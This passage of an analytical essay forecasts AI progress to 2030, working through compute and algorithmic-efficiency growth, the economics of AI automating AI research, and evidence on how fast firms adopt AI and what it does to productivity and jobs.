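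Growth has since sped up. The record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. A data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity and cost $35 billion. The earlier trend, starting from a 300-megawatt system in March 2025, would not have produced a site that large until early 2027.

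Local grids are likely to cause delays before a global energy shortage does. A company can usually build a data centre faster than a utility can build new power lines. Developers can get around this by generating their own power or spreading a training run over several sites, though both add to the cost.

Capital spending by the large cloud companies is approaching $1 trillion a year. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would together spend more on investment in the third quarter than their operations brought in. They would have to cover the difference by drawing on savings, borrowing or selling shares. They can do so for some time, but their investors would have more say in how fast they build.

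To recover $1 trillion over five years with a 10% annual return, investors must earn about $264 billion a year after running costs, and that pays for only one year's investment. Buildings last longer than chips, which lowers the figure somewhat. AI companies' own bills are rising even faster. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year and had reached an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At this pace, it would pass $1 trillion a year in early 2029. Its growth will almost certainly slow before then, unless AI has become a very large part of the economy.

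### Algorithms

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less computing power. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Anson Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing power required was falling about sixfold a year, which compounds to 36-fold over two years. They put many models and tests on a single scale, using only the test results, and then compared how much computing power different models needed to reach the same level. An earlier estimate by Ho and others was 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about 1.3 to 6.3, so the new figure is near the top of the old range.

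Kaplan goes further and says that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. He also says that outsiders have usually overestimated how much computing power Anthropic's models took to train. If he is right, estimates like Ho's may be too low. Suppose outsiders estimate that a new model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train when it took 10²⁶, but are right about a model from three years earlier. They would miss a fivefold gain in efficiency over three years, or 1.7-fold a year, and the true rate would be about tenfold a year instead of sixfold. If they overestimated both models by the same factor, the rate wouldn't change.

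Kaplan's figure covers most, but not all, of the Claude models released in 2026, and a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that the largest may well have used more. The cost of training one model also leaves out the experiments that came before it. A company might run thousands of small tests to find a method that makes the final run cheap, and outsiders would see only the final run.

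These estimates miss some engineering progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of keeping chips busy as developers link more of them together. If a company has many more chips than last year but uses them just as fully, its measured efficiency hasn't changed, even though its engineers may have worked hard to keep it from falling.

Because of these problems, any split of progress between algorithms and computing power is approximate. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithms account for 60–80% of overall progress. Counted in doublings, sixfold gains from algorithms and 2.5-fold growth in computing power would put the algorithms' share at 66%, which is within that range.

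### A projection to 2030

The following projection assumes that spending on chips keeps rising, but by less each year. It sets the stock of computing power at the end of 2026 to 1. When purchases have grown 2.5-fold a year for some time, the latest year's purchases make up 60% of the stock. The projection also assumes that computing power per dollar improves by 50% every year and that nobody retires old chips.

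In 2027, for example, spending rises by 50%. Purchases are then 0.6 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 1.35, and the stock grows from 1 to 2.35.

| End of year | Growth in spending on the slower path | Stock on the slower path | Stock if spending stays flat | Stock if the recent trend continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 50% | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 2028 | 30% | 5.0 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| 2029 | 20% | 9.7 | 5.3 | 15.6 |
| 2030 | 10% | 17.5 | 8.3 | 39.1 |

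On the slower path, the world has 45% as much computing power in 2030 as it would have had on the trend. Even if spending doesn't grow, the stock of computing power grows more than eightfold in four years.

If the trend continues and capital spending rises in line with spending on chips, it would grow from an assumed $1 trillion a year to $7.7 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of current American output. On the slower path, it would reach $2.6 trillion.

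Electricity may be the tighter limit. If AI uses 30 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and each unit of computing needs 20% less power every year, the trend requires about 480 gigawatts in 2030, roughly the average power use of the United States. The slower path requires about 215 gigawatts, and the flat-spending path about 100. A forecaster who doubts that utilities can supply 215 gigawatts by 2030 should therefore use a forecast closer to the flat-spending path, even if investors are willing to pay for more.

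The next table shows the growth in computing power multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency over the four years. This calculation assumes that training runs grow in line with the total stock of computing power.

| Scenario | Computing power | Efficiency | Combined gain | Doublings | Share of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues, algorithms improve sixfold a year | 39 | 1,296 | 50,600 | 15.6 | 100% |
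| Spending slows, algorithms improve sixfold a year | 17.5 | 1,296 | 22,700 | 14.5 | 93% |
| Spending slows, algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year | 17.5 | 39 | 685 | 9.4 | 60% |
| Spending stays flat, algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year | 8.3 | 39 | 325 | 8.3 | 53% |

The last column counts doublings because capability tends to rise by similar steps each time the inputs double. If Epoch's index kept gaining 14 points a year in the trend scenario, it would rise by 56 points in four years. If its gains were proportional to the doublings, it would rise by about 52, 34 and 30 points in the other three scenarios, so progress would be slower but wouldn't stop.

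The uncertainty about algorithms matters far more here than the slowdown in spending. Slower spending removes about one doubling, while lowering efficiency gains from sixfold to 2.5-fold removes five. But slower spending could also slow progress on algorithms, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Kaplan himself calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The 93% figure is therefore probably too high if spending slows. How much too high depends on how well researchers, or AI systems working in their place, can find better methods with fewer experiments.

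## Work out whether AI research by AI offsets diminishing returns

AI systems already do some of the work of finding better algorithms. If better algorithms make better AI researchers, and those find still better algorithms, progress could speed up even if spending didn't. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, traces the idea to I. J. Good, an early computer scientist who wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". Some researchers think this loop has begun. Others compare today's AI tools to spreadsheets, which also made people faster at their jobs but didn't start such a loop.

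AI research done by AI is the strongest argument for gains that speed up, because it relies on a specific mechanism that economists know roughly how to test. The outcome depends on whether AI systems get better at research faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find.

### How fast ideas get harder to find

Economists describe research with an idea-production function, a formula that relates research effort to new knowledge. A simple version of the one Charles Jones published in 1995 is

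growth rate of A = c × R / A^β

A is the level of knowledge, R is the research effort in a year and c is a constant. If β is above zero, ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows, and each doubling of A takes 2^β times as much effort as the one before. With β = 1, for example, successive doublings might take 1, 2, 4 and 8 years of one person's work.

Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). The density of computer chips has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but by 2014 keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start. They found research productivity falling almost everywhere they looked, including in farming and medicine.

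The useful number for AI is r = 1/β, the number of times A doubles each time the total effort so far doubles. For chips, effort rose 18-fold, or about 4 doublings, while density doubled about 21 times, so r was about 5. For the American economy, the 2020 estimate implies an r of about a third. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but at very different speeds.

### The condition for acceleration

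Now let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms, and suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Three steps show whether progress speeds up.

1. When efficiency doubles, the same chips do twice as much research a year.
2. The next doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one.
3. It therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long.

That factor is below 1 only if r is above 1, meaning that doubling the total research effort more than doubles efficiency. With r = 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before. With r = 0.7, each takes 35% longer. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

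| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months for the 2nd doubling | 5.3 | 6 | 8.1 |
| Months for the 5th doubling | 3.8 | 6 | 19.7 |
| Months for the 10th doubling | 2.1 | 6 | 87 |
| Total time for 5 doublings | 2.0 years | 2.5 years | 4.9 years |
| Total time for 10 doublings | 3.1 years | 5 years | 27 years |

With r = 1.2, the doubling times shrink so fast that efficiency becomes infinite after 55 months, which economists call a singularity. That can't happen, so something the formula leaves out must slow growth first, perhaps that the algorithms are approaching the best possible ones. But after ten doublings, efficiency would already be about a thousand times higher.

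The other case is less gloomy than it looks, because the number of chips isn't fixed. Suppose chips grow by c doublings a year and efficiency by a doublings. Research effort then grows by c + a, and efficiency grows by r times that:

a = r(c + a), so a = rc/(1 − r)

If chips grow 2.5-fold a year, c is 1.32. With r = 0.7, efficiency would grow by 3.1 doublings a year under full automation, compared with 0.9 doublings if research effort grew only as fast as the chips. Full automation would therefore more than triple the pace of algorithmic progress even though r is below 1. The pace would then hold steady unless chip growth slowed, in which case it would fall.

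Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. If research effort across the field doubled about twice a year, as OpenAI's computing power did, the sixfold estimate of yearly algorithmic progress implies an r of 1.3, and the older 2.5-fold estimate implies about 0.7. Staff probably grew more slowly than computing power, which would raise both figures somewhat.

Historical data are also a poor guide, because they come from a period of fairly steady growth. A sudden tenfold rise in research effort might bring less progress than those data suggest, since many AI researchers could end up trying the same things. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the return to research outside steady growth among the things economists have yet to measure.

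### Loops through chips and the economy

Better algorithms are only one way for AI to improve AI. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several linked research sectors and find two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive, so better software helps design better chips, which run more software. In the economic loop, AI raises output, which pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

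Small contributions can matter, as some simplified arithmetic shows, though it is not the paper's own calibration. If total AI capacity doubles, fully automated software research with r = 0.7 adds 0.7 of a further doubling. If AI does 5% of chip research, and r there is 5 as in the chip-density figures, better chips add another 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. The total is 0.95, just short of the 1 that acceleration requires. If the extra output also pays for 0.1 of a doubling in the number of chips, the total reaches 1.05 and growth accelerates.

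In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in the other sectors produce a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if task automation advances fast enough.

The paper makes a good case that looking at software alone understates the possible acceleration. It is much less useful for predicting when that acceleration would happen, because the simulation assumes full automation of software research. The loops also run at different speeds. A company can adopt a better algorithm within days, while a better chip needs a factory, and the profits that pay for the next factory come later still. Forecasters also shouldn't make too much of the exact threshold, because paths just above and below it stay close together for the first several doublings. With a total of 0.95,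 each doubling takes 4% longer than the last, and with 1.05, it takes 3% less time.

### Whether experiments hold research back

The main objection is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and automation supplies more researchers without supplying more chips.

Suppose a research project takes ten days, with four spent thinking and programming and six spent waiting for experiments to run. An infinitely fast AI researcher would cut the project to six days, making research only 1.7 times as fast. The bottleneck is milder if researchers can partly make up for scarce chips by thinking harder. If doubling the AI workforce brings only half a doubling of research effort when the chips for experiments stay the same, an r of 1.2 is effectively 0.6, and r must exceed 2 rather than 1 for progress to accelerate.

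OpenAI itself takes the objection seriously. In September 2026 it announced that it had an "automated research intern", able to carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The announcement also warned that computing power could become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks ease, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. The record doesn't refute the objection, because OpenAI also had more computing power by then.

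One reply is that better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need. If a model of a given quality takes half as much computing power to train, the same chips can test twice as many ideas on models of that quality. This helps less when an idea has to be tested on the largest models, which keep growing.

A stronger reply is that a better researcher needs fewer experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The AI under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a second AI, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each run had 40 hours on a single H100 chip. Twenty-four experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind attempted the tasks under the same conditions, with at least two experts on each task. The best human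 attempt on each task set the standard for comparison.

The score is the computing time behind the expert's best result divided by the time the AI needed to match it. If the expert's result took 40 hours and the AI matched it in 20, the AI scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The best models' score had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. At the recent rate, the score would grow 16-fold in a year. The 95% interval for the doubling time is 1.7 to 5 months, so the yearly gain could be anywhere from about 5-fold to 130-fold.

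However, the models' final results did not accelerate in this way. The ratio of their results to the experts' doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. The two findings are compatible because results improve slowly late in a run. If a researcher's result is log₂ of the hours used, for example, an expert ends at 5.3 after 40 hours. A researcher who needs half as many hours for every result ends at 6.3 in the same time, which is only 19% better. An economist who cares about how good AI becomes should look at the final results as well as the time saved.

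TasteVal is good evidence that AI can get more out of a fixed supply of chips, at least on small problems with quick, clear feedback. It doesn't test whether AI can choose which problems are worth solving, because people set the tasks. Choosing problems well is also harder to measure. When Anthropic built a test of judgement about proposals for AI safety research, it estimated that human researchers would agree with the test's answers only 77% of the time.

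The last reply is METR's finding, from its investigation of Anthropic, that there was no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months. Infobae reports that METR changed its view of possible bottlenecks several times during the work and has no confidence in this conclusion. TheZvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version. On the evidence outsiders can see, the objection is somewhat weaker for the next year or two but still serious over longer periods.

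### How much of the research AI now does

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gave the most detailed public figures so far. The company estimated how often its agents finished research tasks without human help.

| Task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person 2–4 hours, March | 23% |
| Tasks that take a person 2–4 hours, October | 46% |
| Tasks that take a person 4–8 hours, March | 13% |
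| Tasks that take a person 4–8 hours, October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for the systems that serve models to users | 25% |

Doubling an AI agent's success rate can much more than double the time it saves. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and giving it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task from scratch. At a 23% success rate, the average task takes the researcher 0.5 + 0.77 × 3 = 2.8 hours, a saving of only 6%. At 46%, it takes 2.1 hours, a saving of 29%.

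Part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing tasks they have learned the agents are good at. If half of the tasks were monitoring and half were serving code, the rates in the table would average 52%. If three quarters were monitoring, the average would rise to 65.5% with no change in the agents' ability. OpenAI warns about this effect, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026).

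The figures are also of little use for judging AI's contribution to the most valuable part of research, coming up with ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some who worked on pre-training said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Those who worked on post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take a lot of human effort to correct.

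OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. If a team with agents and 70% of its computing power does as well as a team with full computing power and no agents, the agents help about as much as 43% more computing power would (1/0.7 ≈ 1.43). That is a large benefit, but far short of replacing the researchers. The questions were hypothetical, and people may find it hard to imagine working without tools they use all day.

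Activity at OpenAI has grown far more than results. From May to October, the working time of OpenAI's agents per researcher rose 11-fold, to 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, OpenAI's own version of Epoch's capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI measures for the industry. Some of the agents' recent work will show up only in later models, so the gap may narrow.

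Anthropic's results show a larger effect. METR attributed roughly 80% of the company's acceleration to AI, though it stressed how uncertain this share is. Staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and its framing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

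Even a real twelvefold gain for individuals may not speed up the company by much. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, all the work together takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 = 0.54 of the original time, so it gets done about 1.8 times as fast. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

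### The forecast of a superhuman researcher in 2027

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, draws the boldest forecast from this evidence. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term roughly means AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up AI and employ the world's best human team. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

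METR's report was their most important evidence. They calculate that AI now makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it was historically, which is about 80% of the increase implied by METR's 1.9-fold acceleration (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. They then used several methods to find a date.

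| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent trend in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |

The closeness of the dates is weaker support than it seems, because most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic and a mistake there would move several dates at once. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 means that AI's contribution could be from 1.2-fold to 2.6-fold. The full model's date also moves later when the group requires the model to match a smaller speed-up in May as well.

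The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast both later and earlier. In December 2025 it pushed its dates back, and its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, said "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. By April 2026 he had moved his median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. It is reasonable to revise a forecast when the evidence changes, and the group publishes its mistakes, but a forecast that moves by more than a year within months should be given as a wide range.

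A faster pace also doesn't show that r is above 1. AI's share of the research is still rising, which speeds up progress for a while whatever r is. With r = 0.7 and chips growing 2.5-fold a year, full automation would more than triple the pace of algorithmic progress, which would then stay constant. To find out whether r is above 1, economists would need to see whether the pace keeps rising after AI's share stops rising, or measure how much each doubling of research effort raises efficiency. The companies have the data for the second test but haven't published it.

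For a forecast to 2030, a sensible middle case is that AI progress is faster than the recent trend but doesn't keep accelerating. If the whole industry progressed at 1.7 times that trend, Epoch's index would gain about 24 points a year, or 95 points in four years instead of 56. A forecaster who expects more than that should say whether it comes from further automation, an r above 1 or more chips, because each could fail separately.

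## Estimate how fast capable systems are put to use

Faster AI research raises output only once firms and households use what it produces. Diffusion, the spread of a technology from first availability to ordinary use, has so far been much slower than the growth in AI capability.

### From a capable system to more output

Whether a firm gains by giving a task to AI depends on reliability, cost and liability. Suppose a firm pays a clerk $6 to process an invoice, and an AI system does it for 50 cents but makes mistakes that cost $200 each to fix. Ignoring the clerk's own mistakes, the firm saves money if the system gets fewer than 2.75% of invoices wrong (5.50/200). If the firm must also pay legal damages, bringing the cost of a mistake to $2,000, the system has to get fewer than 0.275% wrong. One firm can therefore profit from a system that would lose money for another. Cheaper AI hardly helps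 in this example, because with $200 mistakes even a free system would have to get fewer than 3% of invoices wrong.

The system also has to work with the firm's records and software. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed executives at American firms for *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026) and found that adoption was widespread but shallow. According to *Umělá inteligence jde zatím jen po povrchu*, a Czech report on the survey from Patria.cz, firms that had not invested in AI in 2025 cited outdated technology, a lack of skilled staff, worries about misuse of data and doubts about what AI can do. Better models directly reduce only the last of these obstacles.

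Next, the firm has to reorganise its work. If AI drafts contracts in minutes but the only lawyer who can approve them has a full diary, clients wait as long as before. If the firm does get more done, it needs customers for the extra output. Otherwise the gain has to come from using fewer hours of work, and it adds to GDP only if the hours saved are used to produce something else.

Anthropic's forecast shows how much reliability alone can matter. From the time its model Claude saved on individual tasks, the company had estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to the growth of American labour productivity (output per hour worked) over a decade. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, January 2026) also estimated how often Claude succeeded, and found that it did so less often on longer tasks. Allowing for failures cut the estimate to about 1.0–1.2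 points.

Even that correction may be too small if it only multiplies the time saved by the success rate, because a failed attempt also wastes the user's time. This happens with OpenAI's research agents. But the conversations with Claude date from November 2025, and later models fail less often.

### How a chain of steps loses gains

Software shows most clearly how gains shrink before they reach the customer, because programmers leave a record of every stage. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, and compared what the two did next. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents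 that work alone.

| Stage | Activity as a multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases, the versions that developers package for users, rose by only 30%. Both numbers would fit a release that takes 36 hours of coding and 64 hours of other work. Coding 2.8 times as fast would cut the total from 100 hours to 77, so the same team could finish 30% more releases. Even instant coding would allow only 56% more. The actual split is unknown, but Demirer and colleagues also attribute the smaller rise in releases to people becoming the bottleneck in later stages such as review.

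The gain shrinks again when the software reaches customers. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps has grown moderately overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not grown. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The data don't distinguish between these explanations, and they exclude software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit could be.

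A company that changes how it works can do better than the average developer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their pull requests within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. Output per developer barely changed when the order came. It rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, kept rising with practice, and was nearly double across the company in April 2026, ten months after the order.

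Each reviewer then had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Automated review came to cover more changes than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes the company later had to undo did not rise, which is encouraging, but some faults take longer than a few months to appear. The company got little benefit in its older code, so firms that depend on old systems should expect less.

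The two studies have different headline numbers but found similar increases in pull requests, to 2.5 times the old level in one and about twice in the other. The 30% figure is for a later stage of production, and He and colleagues did not measure the company's sales. A forecaster should therefore check which stage a productivity study measured before applying its result to output.

### What the Federal Reserve's staff found

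Carollo, Crane and two other economists at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, reviewed the evidence for the whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (November 2026). They expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually, but they find only small ones so far. Productivity growth has picked up in recent years, mostly for reasons that predate generative AI. They finished most of the analysis in June, before the latest models and the autumn's adoption figures came out.

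Investment is the clearest effect. 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese news report on the review, reports that plans for new American data centres totalled more than $1 trillion in 2025, up from nearly $300 billion in 2024. In the review's middle scenario, spending related to data centres reaches an annual rate of over $880 billion by the end of 2027, more than 2% of GDP. Delays could hold this back. Some gas turbines, for example, now take more than five years to arrive instead of two.

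About half of the money spent on the AI boom goes on imports, which add nothing to American GDP. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that data-centre construction had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Higher share prices also make households feel richer and spend more, and including this effect brings the total to 0.6%. These estimates come from a single model and leave out any productivity gains from AI.

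Investment also supports growth only while it is rising. If data-centre spending reached $880 billion a year and stayed there, it would keep GDP at a higher level but add nothing to growth the following year. Forecasters shouldn't count strong growth during the construction boom as evidence that AI has made other firms more productive.

The boom has also raised some prices. In the year to March 2026, consumer prices for a group of goods that includes computers, software and video equipment rose almost 8%, after falling about 3% a year over the previous three years. Since January 2025, inflation has been about 5 percentage points higher in the categories most exposed to data-centre demand than in the typical category. The effect on overall inflation is noticeable but limited. AI could eventually lower prices by cutting firms' costs, but the review finds no sign of this yet.

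The evidence on jobs is mixed. Some studies find less hiring of young people in occupations where AI can do much of the work, but firms facing such changes report retraining staff more often than dismissing them. The affected occupations also make up too little of total employment for any effect to show clearly in the national figures.

The review's most useful numbers for a forecaster measure how intensively AI is used. More than 40% of workers use AI at work, but only about 10% use it every day. Firms tend to use it in a few functions, such as marketing or computer support, and relatively little in research and development, where it could raise long-run growth the most.

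### How many firms use AI

Estimates of firm adoption run from about 20% to 78% in the Federal Reserve review, and the newest figures differ just as widely.

| Who counts as a user | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services | September 2025 | 10% |
| Firms using AI in any business function | November 2025 | 17.3% |
| The same | September–October 2026 | 24.6% |
| The same, firms with at least 250 employees | October 2026 | 40.7% |
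| Businesses paying for an AI product | September 2026 | more than 50% |
| Small businesses in a Goldman Sachs programme | August 2026 | 86% |

The first four rows come from a Census Bureau survey that goes to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Most of the apparent jump between September and November 2025 comes from a change in the survey question. The old question asked about using AI to make goods or services, and by that measure adoption had risen from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10%, according to Goldschlag. The Census Bureau then broadened the question to cover "any of its business functions", so the two series aren't comparable. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tracks the new series, shows a rise of 7.3 percentage points in under eleven months.

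The figure for large firms is an average of six surveys from *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026). Large firms use AI more, so the share of workers employed at firms that use AI is higher than the share of firms that use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, and that these firms employed 32% of workers. Not all of those workers necessarily used AI, because a firm counts as a user even if only one department uses it.

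The last two rows measure something different from the others. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) counts businesses that pay for AI, whatever they do with it. The Goldman Sachs survey covers people who had taken its business course, who are probably keener than most owners to try new tools. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that even in this group, only 15% of all the businesses surveyed had fully built AI into their core operations. That 15% is more useful for forecasting output than the 86% adoption rate.

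Firms' own plans are a fair guide to AI adoption over a few months, but they offer little help in forecasting adoption in 2030. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% of firms at the start of 2025 expected to use AI within six months, and adoption at the end of June matched this.

### Jobs and earnings so far

The best-known evidence that AI has begun to affect jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses American payroll records from ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. The August 2026 revision includes data to June. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% after November 2022, while employment in less exposed occupations grew by about 10%. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less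 exposed ones (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

Earlier versions of the study gave 13% and then 16%, and the Federal Reserve review cites a 16% decline. These figures are not directly comparable with the latest 19%, because they came from a different calculation that adjusted for changes at each firm. On the new measure, the gap grew steadily from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, though more slowly than the headlines imply.

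Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. AI may still have contributed, because the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them.

Denmark provides a sharper test because researchers there could see which workplaces had adopted AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations in late 2024 and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, people who used chatbots had fared no differently from similar people who didn't. The estimates rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2%. Young people's employment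 in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but the workplaces that had adopted chatbots did not drive the fall.

This counts against the simplest explanation, in which a firm buys AI and then stops hiring graduates. AI could still reduce hiring in other ways. A firm might hire fewer beginners because it expects to use AI later, or because a competitor with AI has taken some of its customers. The data also end in December 2024, before agents could do long programming tasks.

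The Danish results also don't show that AI left productivity unchanged, because Humlum and Vestergaard had firms' accounts only up to 2022 and couldn't measure what the adopters produced. Among chatbot users, 85% put the time they saved into other work tasks, which could raise output without changing anyone's hours or pay. Some of the new work was checking what the AI had written.

### Why productivity may dip before it rises

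The productivity J-curve, which Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described in 2021, is the main argument for expecting larger gains later. A new general-purpose technology needs investment in training, redesigned processes and new ways of organising a firm. Statisticians count the hours spent on this investment but little of what those hours create, so measured productivity is at first too low. When the investment pays off, measured productivity is too high, because output comes partly from assets that never appeared in the accounts.

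In a hypothetical economy, 100 workers each produce one unit a year. For three years, four of them stop producing and redesign how everyone works.

| | Before | Years 1–3 | From year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers making products | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Output per producing worker | 1 | 1 | 1.06 |
| Measured output | 100 | 96 | 106 |
| Output including the redesign work | 100 | 100 | 106 |

Measured productivity falls by 4%, from 100 to 96, and later jumps by 10.4%, to 106. The true gain is a one-time 6%. A forecaster who noticed only the jump would overestimate the gain by almost three quarters, and one who extended the jump into later years would also mistake a one-time rise in productivity for a lasting increase in its growth rate.

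Denmark has widespread use, heavy spending on training and supervision, and no visible effect on pay, as one would expect in the dip. But a technology that never raises productivity produces the same early figures. To tell the two apart, a forecaster can check whether firms that made these investments two or three years ago now produce more than similar firms that didn't.

Electricity is the usual historical example. Public power stations opened in American cities in the 1880s, but the economic historian Paul David showed in 1990 that electric motors still supplied under 5% of factories' mechanical power around 1900. They took another two decades to reach half. Early adopters often replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The larger gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the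 floor to suit the work but often required a new building. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened.

AI should spread faster than that, because it runs on computers and phones that people already own. In Danish workplaces that neither encouraged nor provided chatbots, about 40% of workers had used one at work. Appel and colleagues estimate that use of Claude per person could even out across American states in two to five years, compared with about half a century for major technologies of the past. They base this on three months of change in one company's product, and they did not find use evening out between countries. AI can also do some of the work that slows its adoption, as it did with code review at the software company.

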